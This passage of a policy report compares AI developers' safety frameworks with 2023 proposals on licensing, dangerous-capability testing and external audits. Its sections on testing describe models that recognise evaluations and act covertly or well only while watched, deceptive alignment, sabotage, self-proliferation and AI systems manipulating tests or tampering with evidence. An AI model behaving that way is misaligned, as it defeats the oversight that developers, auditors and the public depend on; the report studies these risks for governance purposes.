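| A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

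The table does not cover the situation in the collective-action argument, where Anthropic is close to a less careful competitor. The company has not promised to delay in that case. In version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The company has changed this definition twice since February. In version 3.0, the threshold was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly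 because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes, the model would not cross the threshold. The newer wording is clearer, and Anthropic says the threshold is difficult to define, but the company is still setting the condition for its own obligation to stop.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide how it affects development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to help hold the company to its public mission, learn of the decision afterwards.

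Anthropic needs more approval than for an ordinary release if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that it adds little to risks that other developers already impose. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. Outside reviewers can comment on some reports, but they cannot block a decision.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice or get agreement from anyone outside the company. It can change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap more easily, because it does not treat them as hard commitments. However, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) publicly archives goals that the company has completed or substantially modified.

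### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under its beta framework of December 2023, OpenAI scored each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories of risk, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

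Version 2, of April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report from that month, a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development as well.

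The response depends on the kind of risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, found that a High rating in biology leads to security controls and, for external deployment, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in AI self-improvement leads only to security controls. The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified the response to Critical models. Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The framework therefore commits OpenAI to stop training, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard.

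Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the loss of the two lower levels. It conceded that they triggered little, since OpenAI could release Medium models anyway, but argued that the fuller scale had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. The change in how OpenAI assesses safeguards may be more important. Under the beta version, safeguards had to bring a model down to a named level. Under version 2, they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a broader judgement, although the framework gives guidance on making it.

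Leadership still makes the final decision in version 2, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same internal process. Company staff also decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level.

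Version 2 also introduced a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions for itself:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

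These conditions make the clause less permissive than the headlines suggested, and the requirement to announce the change would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and the last one would be easy to meet if the competitor had hardly any safeguards.

OpenAI has been moving towards earlier intervention since August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Until OpenAI publishes its rewritten framework, these are changes in practice, and the formal rule for a High model still applies mainly at deployment.

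### Google DeepMind's response plans

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no further measures. The company sets lower warning thresholds so that testers can raise the alarm before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches a warning threshold, the company writes a response plan.

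Under the 2024 framework, if a model reached this point before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. This was weaker than Anthropic's promise at the time, because better testing could replace a pause. The aim was still that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security or be deployed without appropriate safeguards.

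The February 2025 revision was clearer about who decides. Internal governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, would review and approve response plans. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after such a body found the safety case adequate. If a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim" to share information with government authorities, which would warn them but not give them power to prevent the release. The newer governance section in version 3.1 gives little detail, as the newsletter analysis found, so the public still has little information for judging how an internal disagreement would end.

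In the 2025 text, Google DeepMind also argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry applies them. It described these as recommendations for the industry and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not list conditions it had to meet before relaxing its safeguards, and unlike Anthropic, it did not name situations in which it would have to delay.

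By early 2026, each company had made some of its safeguards depend on what its competitors did. OpenAI's clause applies in response to a specific release by another developer. Google DeepMind's could apply before anyone has released anything, and Anthropic's determines when a delay is compulsory. A licence covering all developers in a jurisdiction would largely remove the need for such clauses among those developers, but not for competitors abroad.

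### One model under every regime

Suppose tests at the end of training show that a new model helps people with a basic scientific education get much further towards making a known biological weapon than a search engine would. The model is also useful for ordinary work. The developer's filters block most dangerous requests, but skilled testers can still get round them. The developer wants to sell access to the model while keeping the weights to itself.

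| Regime | Where the model falls | Training | Release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to develop and deploy | Severe risks with some safe uses, or the highest tier if the safeguards are not reliable enough | Needs a development licence | Only after approval | Public authority |
| Supervision without a licence | The same tiers | May continue within the standards | Allowed if the model meets the standards, with penalties afterwards if it does not | Company first, then the authority |
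| Anthropic, 2023 | ASL-3 | Pause on more powerful models until ASL-3 safeguards are ready | Not until the safeguards are ready | Company |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | First weapons threshold | May continue | With protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, 2023 | High before safeguards | May continue, with stronger security | Only if safeguards reduce the score to Medium | Leadership, subject to the board |
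| OpenAI, version 2 | High | May continue, with security controls | Once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Leadership, subject to the board |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Critical level for helping non-experts | On hold, or more precise testing, if safeguards are not ready | Not without appropriate safeguards | Company |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical level for weapons assistance | May continue, with matching security | After approval of the safety case | Internal governance bodies |

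Under all of these regimes, including the regulation paper's risk tiers, the outcome would depend on how reliable the safeguards were, and none would ban the model outright because of what it can do. The decisive issue in the example is therefore the weakness of the filters, and the regimes differ mostly in who decides whether the filters are good enough.

The outcome is clearest under the licence and OpenAI's 2023 rules. An applicant with leaky filters would have to wait until the authority accepted them, and OpenAI would have had to keep the model's rating at High and withhold it. Anthropic's 2023 policy would also have blocked the release, and would have barred the company from training anything more powerful in the meantime. Under its current policy, Anthropic still plans to keep strong protections regardless of what other companies do. But the Appendix A commitments to delay would not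 apply to a model that can help novices make weapons but cannot automate AI research. If the protections proved inadequate, the two executives would decide whether to stop.

If, in the same example, a competitor has already released a similar model with no filters, OpenAI could consider lowering its requirements under its four conditions, and Google DeepMind could argue that the industry had not adopted comparable measures. Anthropic could argue that its own model added little to the danger, but if this argument played a major role, the board and the trust would have to approve it.

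A licensing authority might accept the same argument, since the regulation paper recommended that assessments compare the world with and without the model. If anyone can obtain the competitor's model, the new one adds less risk, so a regulator applying this principle might approve it. However, the competitor would have needed a licence too, so its unfiltered model should not have reached the market. The regulator could also withdraw that model if the competitor still controlled access to it.

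### What the texts alone can show

The texts are good evidence about formal powers. Under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nobody outside the company can veto a release. The texts also show when each promise applied. Anthropic had a general pause commitment in January 2026 but not in March.

A company's framework is limited evidence of what the company would do, because it may do less or more than the text suggests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A reader of the policy could not have known this. The current text, however, may make Anthropic look less willing to stop than it is. In November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of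 its next one by six weeks, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described these steps as voluntary, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead.

The key phrases are also open to interpretation. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, while OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Anthropic admits that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Two companies could therefore adopt the same wording and hold their models to very different standards.

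Comparing only the texts probably also makes the licence look better than it would be in practice. Companies have revised their frameworks several times and used them in some real decisions, which has exposed the frameworks' weaknesses. The licence in the regulation paper is still a proposal, with no agency to run it and no detailed standard to apply, so nobody has yet seen how a regulator would treat a company that insisted its filters were good enough.

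## Testing before release in the papers and the frameworks

To judge whether a model's filters are good enough, people need to know what the model can do without them. Both 2023 papers recommended that developers test this before release (measure 5) and again afterwards (measure 8). The companies' frameworks cover part of the testing the papers recommended, although companies could do all of it without a law requiring it. Since 2023, the companies have also replaced most of their numerical testing rules with judgement.

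### The nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities and said the list was incomplete. The table compares them with the three frameworks, using Google DeepMind's version 3.0 of September 2025. OpenAI's version 2 divides risks into "tracked" categories, which have thresholds, and "research" categories, which the company studies but has not yet given thresholds.

| Capability | What the model could do | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
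|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without detection | No threshold | Tracked | Critical level |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep them consistent | In part, under sabotage | Research, in part | In part, under misalignment |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and get them to act against their judgement | No | Removed in 2025 | Critical level |
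| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence | No | No | No |
| Weapons acquisition | Help to build weapons or get hold of existing ones | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many steps and adapt them to setbacks | In part, under sabotage | Research | No separate level |
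| AI development | Build or improve other AI systems | Threshold | Tracked | Critical level |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and whether it is in training, in testing or in use | No | No | In part, under misalignment |
| Self-proliferation | Escape, earn money and run copies of itself | No longer a threshold | Research | Critical level in 2024 only |

All three companies set thresholds for weapons and for AI development, but they give less coverage to abilities that would mainly help a model escape human oversight, such as situational awareness. Shevlane and colleagues included these abilities because they thought the riskiest cases would combine several capabilities, and because a user or another AI system could supply whatever the model lacked. Testing each domain separately could miss such a combination. Anthropic partly addressed this in October 2024 by requiring its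 testers to map whole threat scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a route to harm and the missing abilities that currently hold the attacker back.

### Persuasion and other disputed risks

The companies differ most clearly on persuasion, which both papers treated as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues gave "persuading or inducing a human to commit a crime" as an example of what developers should test for, and Google DeepMind was already working on persuasion tests in 2023. In one, a game called "Make-me-say", a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

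OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It now tracks a risk only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly, since its effects can build up slowly and are hard to measure. A framework built on such criteria will therefore tend to leave out gradual political harm, which Shevlane and colleagues had counted as extreme if it significantly eroded public discourse.

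Anthropic never included persuasion in its framework. In 2024 it recognised the potential risk in a footnote but said that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments. Google DeepMind added a critical level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. So a company can write a threshold for persuasion, though it may not be able to measure reliably whether a model has reached it.

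None of the three frameworks sets a threshold for political strategy, and all handle deception indirectly. Anthropic's sabotage threshold includes a moderate capacity for "subterfuge". In February 2025, Google DeepMind began addressing deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's.

Anthropic has narrowed its coverage elsewhere. Its 2023 policy named weapons and cyber threats as examples of misuse, and in 2024 the company put cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" instead of giving them a threshold. The February 2026 rewrite removed cyber operations along with radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI noted that Anthropic gave no reason for the removal, and suggested that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. That view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's designation of its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity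 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic describes the policy as covering only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, so it may still test for these abilities, but the policy no longer commits it to act on the results.

The companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. If everyone's models improve, the regulation paper's comparison of the world with and without a model can make each new one look harmless. Anthropic guarded against this in 2023 by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline, and its current threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. OpenAI similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

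### Testing what a model tends to do

Capability tests do not measure whether a model would use its abilities harmfully. For alignment evaluations, Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing whether a model seeks power, colludes with other AI systems against human interests, and resists attempts by malicious users to access its dangerous abilities. They expected these to be the hardest tests to build. For example, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent it.

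The regulation paper's "controllability" is broader and begins with more ordinary failures. Anderljung and colleagues wanted evaluators to check whether users find a model's answers appropriate, whether it invents facts or produces toxic text, and whether it refuses harmful requests even when someone tries to trick it. They also wanted tests of whether a model could deceive its evaluators, and research into the internal processes behind its behaviour.

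The first frameworks included little testing of models' propensities. Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test measured whether a model could replicate itself, not whether it was inclined to. Propensity has since become more prominent. Anthropic now includes alignment evaluations in its Risk Reports and plans to systematically assess its models' behaviour, including their internal workings, as they approach automated AI research. The frameworks have moved closer to the evaluation paper in this area than in any other since 2023, although the tests remain immature.

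### Elicitation and safety margins

A test reveals a dangerous ability only if the testers can get the model to show it, a process researchers call elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues recommended using prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to do this. They also wanted developers to test both the base model and the finished one, since safety training can hide what the model learned earlier, and to test with and without external tools.

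Anthropic's first policy set numerical thresholds for testing. A model would reach ASL-3 if it had a dangerous ability either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. For autonomous replication, the threshold was a 50 per cent success rate on a published set of tasks. Testers also had to leave a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model would cross the test thresholds well before it became dangerous.

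Anthropic dropped the 1 per cent rule and the sixfold margin in October 2024. According to its changelog, it replaced them with more general requirements to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling would affect the results. Anthropic argued that particular methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be. Its first year supports the second point, because in one domain it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold margin, as its techniques could not produce confident predictions.

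The same review makes a strict rule on elicitation look more useful. Some of Anthropic's tests left out chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Shevlane and colleagues had used that technique as their example of an ability that researchers found only months after a model appeared. Anthropic judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low, but its testers could not have learned which techniques they had forgotten from a general duty to try as hard as an attacker would.

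OpenAI and Google DeepMind never set a comparable percentage. OpenAI's beta framework called for testing the "worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse and without safeguards. Version 2 keeps much of this approach, using models that almost never refuse the test questions and giving them the best available supporting software. Google DeepMind relies on its lower warning thresholds to provide a margin.

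### How often the companies promised to test

Anthropic described frequent testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve" as one of the two main parts of its first policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied their first testing schedules to effective compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a time limit because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without another large training run.

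| Framework | Trigger in effective compute | Trigger in time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Every increase of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase, as an aim | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim |
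| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A fourfold increase | 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No fixed multiple | "Regularly" |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | No fixed multiple | No fixed interval for tests |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | No fixed multiple | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |

Suppose a company tests a model and then trains a successor with ten times the effective compute, for example by using five times as many operations and algorithms that get twice as much out of each one. The number of rounds is the number of times the company can multiply its interval by itself without passing ten:

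- OpenAI's beta framework triggers three rounds, at increases of two, four and eight times.
- Anthropic's first policy triggers one round, at four times. The next would come at sixteen.
- Google DeepMind's first framework also triggers one round, at six times. The next would come at thirty-six.

These are minimum requirements, and OpenAI's beta framework also called for tests before and after training. The gap between the last tested version and the finished model depends on where the run ends. If it ends at ten times the original compute, the last round required by Google DeepMind's rule took place at six times, so the finished model has about 1.7 times the effective compute of the version tested. Under Anthropic's rule the figure is 2.5 times. Google DeepMind's rule leaves the smaller gap in this case, although its testing interval is longer. Anthropic meant its sixfold margin to cover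 such gaps, since effective compute can grow at most fourfold between its required rounds.

The time limit mattered more than the compute trigger under Anthropic's 2023 policy. If the same tenfold rise took nine months at a steady pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2 every three months, so the three-month limit would always come first and require three rounds of tests. The October 2024 rules kept the fourfold compute trigger, which the company would reach after about five and a half months. Neither trigger would apply again before the nine months were over, so only one round would be required.

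Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested three months for a "lightweight" repeat of the risk assessment, so Anthropic's original commitment was more demanding than the paper's proposal. The company could have kept a light check every three months and added a full assessment every six. Instead, the 2024 policy provided for a "preliminary assessment" to decide whether a full one was needed, mainly by checking whether the model had met either trigger. Anthropic promised to do this "routinely" but set no deadline. A model below both triggers needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

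The October 2024 policy was stricter about uncertainty and required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Inconclusive tests would lead to stronger safeguards, which is close to how a licensing authority would treat an applicant that failed to make its case.

### Before training, inside the company and after release

Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to begin before a large training run. Developers would study earlier and smaller models, try to predict what the new one could do, and test again at intervals during the run. Such predictions are limited because some abilities appear only at larger scale. Anderljung and colleagues suggested testing the partly trained copies that companies routinely save, so that a dangerous ability would not go unnoticed for months. The compute triggers in the first frameworks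 served the same purpose, because they could apply during a run.

Testing a model only at release is too late if the company's own engineers already use it. Shevlane and colleagues said that a model might need testing before internal use, especially as a coding assistant for AI researchers, for instance to see whether it could insert subtle vulnerabilities into code. Anthropic's first policy applied its deployment measures to internal as well as external use. Under the current policy, Risk Reports cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

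Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses such risks, so the model may already be in use when outsiders first read about it. The evaluation paper proposed testing before use. Still, Anthropic's rule is more specific than version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which applies to internal agents that represent a substantial increase in capability and sets no comparable deadline for publication. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research.

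Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to keep track, after release, of how customers build on a model and what researchers publish about improving it, because either could change the risk even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's version 2 covers part of the reassessment they asked for. It applies when the company significantly changes how people can use a model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it, or when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Otherwise, it sets no date for retesting a deployed model.

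Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer, since Anthropic publishes one at least every six months and each covers every publicly deployed model. For each model, Anthropic must give the results of capability and alignment evaluations and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to repeat any particular test for a new report, so Anthropic could reuse an old result with a new argument.

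### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic began to move away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from its thresholds. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Anthropic went further in its 2026 rewrite, saying it cannot give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It now asks for a "strong argument" about the remaining risk, which can draw on tests, safeguards and the limits of likely attackers.

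This approach has an advantage when a simple score would mislead. A model can answer nearly every question in a biology test and still be of little help in a laboratory, where the obstacles may be practical. A company can account for that in an argument, while a fixed threshold would lead it either to adopt costly safeguards it doesn't need or to rewrite the test.

Outsiders find a strong argument much harder to check than a published set of tasks. Anyone with access to a model could, in principle, run the tasks and see whether the model succeeds half the time. GovAI objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only under narrow conditions.

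The 2023 policy was easier to check partly because its tests were crude, and a verifiable result is of little use if the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. A published argument also gives critics more to examine than a pass mark. The stronger part of GovAI's objection is about who judges the argument. When tests were fixed in advance, a bad result constrained the company that ran them, but now the company can weigh that result against other evidence and conclude that the risk is acceptable.

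### How far the science has come

Anderljung and colleagues hoped that evaluations would become standardised, cheap to run, strongly indicative of real danger, and objective, with as little as possible left to the evaluator's discretion. Shevlane and colleagues hoped for tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could see a model approaching a danger point, and for tests that could eventually rule out the possibility that a model was only pretending to be safe.

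Many of the tests have become too easy for the models. One example is the quick biology tests that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy. Once nearly every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show whether one model is more dangerous than the last. A laboratory study may still help show how well the quick tests predict real danger, but it takes too long to settle a release decision that the company has to make within weeks.

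Tests for automated AI research now have the same problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anderljung and colleagues had hoped for nearly the opposite. Anthropic responded cautiously by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy did not yet require one.

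Deception is harder to deal with, because more difficult questions do not solve it. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasted. Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined whether models can recognise tests in a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline reached 0.92. The models did far better than chance, but the result shows only that they can tell tests from real use when asked.

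Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that recognising a test can also change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. Covert behaviour fell when the models were more aware of this and rose when they were less aware, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The study used artificial scenarios and cannot show how often a deployed model would act covertly, but it does show that a low rate of bad behaviour in a test may partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested.

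Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gave this as a reason it could not guarantee meeting its own recommendations on sabotage. For models that can automate research, it recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. The company expects that by the time such models exist, AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments.

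## Outside scrutiny in the papers and the frameworks

A company that judges its own test results can make honest mistakes, and it benefits from reassuring conclusions. Both 2023 papers therefore recommended that outsiders check the developer's work (measure 6). The companies promised little of this in their frameworks. Much of the outside scrutiny since 2023 has come from separate agreements with government institutes and non-profit evaluators.

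### What the papers expected of outsiders

Because testing advanced models takes creativity and judgement, Anderljung and colleagues set five conditions for the audits and red-teaming they recommended:

- **Expertise:** the outsiders have enough experience with the most advanced models to judge them well.
- **Access:** they can test for many kinds of threat under nearly real conditions, using the features that customers would get.
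- **Time and resources:** they have the money, information and time that the level of risk calls for.
- **Reporting:** they publish their results or send them to an appropriate regulator, while protecting privacy, trade secrets and dangerous knowledge.
- **Later changes:** they can quickly assess a proposed change to a released model before the developer makes it.

The paper warned that a shallow audit would create false confidence. Its access condition now looks modest, since a tester with a customer's access can only send requests and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal workings, and many later disputes have been about how much more than a customer an outsider may see.

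The conditions do not specify who chooses or pays the outsiders, or what happens if they find a problem. The paper mentions in a footnote that large projects in finance and construction need an external auditor's sign-off, but it does not propose giving AI auditors that power.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished external research access from external audit. A developer gives outside researchers access to a model, probably through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests), to explore whatever interests them. An auditor has to judge, or help judge, whether the model is safe to deploy or a new one is safe to train. They thought that neither could replace internal testing, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access. They asked policymakers to consider making audits compulsory, though they thought the supply of auditors was under-developed.

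Testing a model also differs from auditing a company's compliance with its own framework. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran its tests on time, had the right people approve the decision and put the promised safeguards in place. A company with a weak framework could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model.

### The frameworks against the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions to the first version of each framework and to a recent version, which for Google DeepMind is from 2025.

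| Framework | Expertise | Access | Time and resources | Reporting | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Expert red-teamers for ASL-3 models, not necessarily outsiders | Not specified | Not specified | No outside report required | No outside role |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Yes, with rules on conflicts of interest | Nearly unredacted Risk Report; no promise of access to the model | 30 days to comment; no rule on funding | Public written review | At the next Risk Report that qualifies |
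| OpenAI beta | Qualified, independent auditors | Enough to reproduce results or review methods | OpenAI decides when | No duty to publish the audit | No fixed rule |
| OpenAI version 2 | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them | Not specified | Not specified | OpenAI publishes its own results | No fixed rule |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Left for future work | Not specified | Not specified | Left for future work | No outside role |
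| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Outside evaluators, if the company needs them | Not specified | Not specified | May inform governments of serious risks | No fixed rule |

Among the first versions of the companies' frameworks, OpenAI's beta went furthest on outside scrutiny. It committed OpenAI to having independent third parties audit its evaluations and safeguards, but left the timing to the company's Safety Advisory Group, leadership or board. In version 2, OpenAI replaced this commitment with third-party testing where it considers the testing warranted and good testers are available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

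Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties. Its 2025 framework allows it to bring in outside evaluators when it needs more evidence of how close a model is to a critical level, but does not require this either.

In all three companies' frameworks, the company picks the outsiders, and they cannot veto a release. Anthropic's current text is the only one of the six with detailed rules on the reviewer's independence.

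### How Anthropic's external review works

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

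The rule is narrow. If Anthropic published a heavily redacted report on a model that helps novices make biological weapons but cannot automate AI research, the policy would not require a review, even though outsiders would have little information. Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, so its own judgement determines whether its other judgements must be reviewed.

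In April 2026, with version 3.2, Anthropic also authorised the trust to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The trust can now start a review even if the executives see no need for one, although the review may stay private.

Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and know how these can mislead. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. Teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation are also unsuitable. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the redactions are reasonable, and then publishes its findings. It must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to criticise the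 company.

However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision by the time the reviewers comment. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It says it will try to move this review ahead of the reviews by the board and the trust. For now, a critical review cannot delay the current decision, though it can embarrass the company or influence its next decision.

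METR's reviews are examples of outside scrutiny in practice. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For a review published in March, METR (2026) received Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Sharing it went beyond Anthropic's minimum rule, because Anthropic had placed the model below the research threshold. The review appeared about a month after the report.

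The next review was much less favourable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

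This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can disagree with Anthropic in public, but not that the criticism changed a decision about a model. METR was also judging a case Anthropic had assembled, which is a smaller task than building an independent one. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D”* notes that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not judge whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

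### Testing by governments and METR

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In August 2024 its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind has also given the British institute access to its models.

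Government testers have more relevant expertise because they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that private evaluators rarely have. They also satisfy part of the reporting condition, since a public body receives the results directly. But neither institute is a regulator, and the agreements are voluntary. The agreements also don't solve the problem of time. When the two institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024, they cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

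METR's early work fell well short of an audit. Then called ARC Evals, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023, and the evaluation paper cited its work when describing external audits. But according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR regarded its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access. It had said that judging GPT-4 reliably would require testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning.

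METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies, because one that dislikes a review could refuse access next time.
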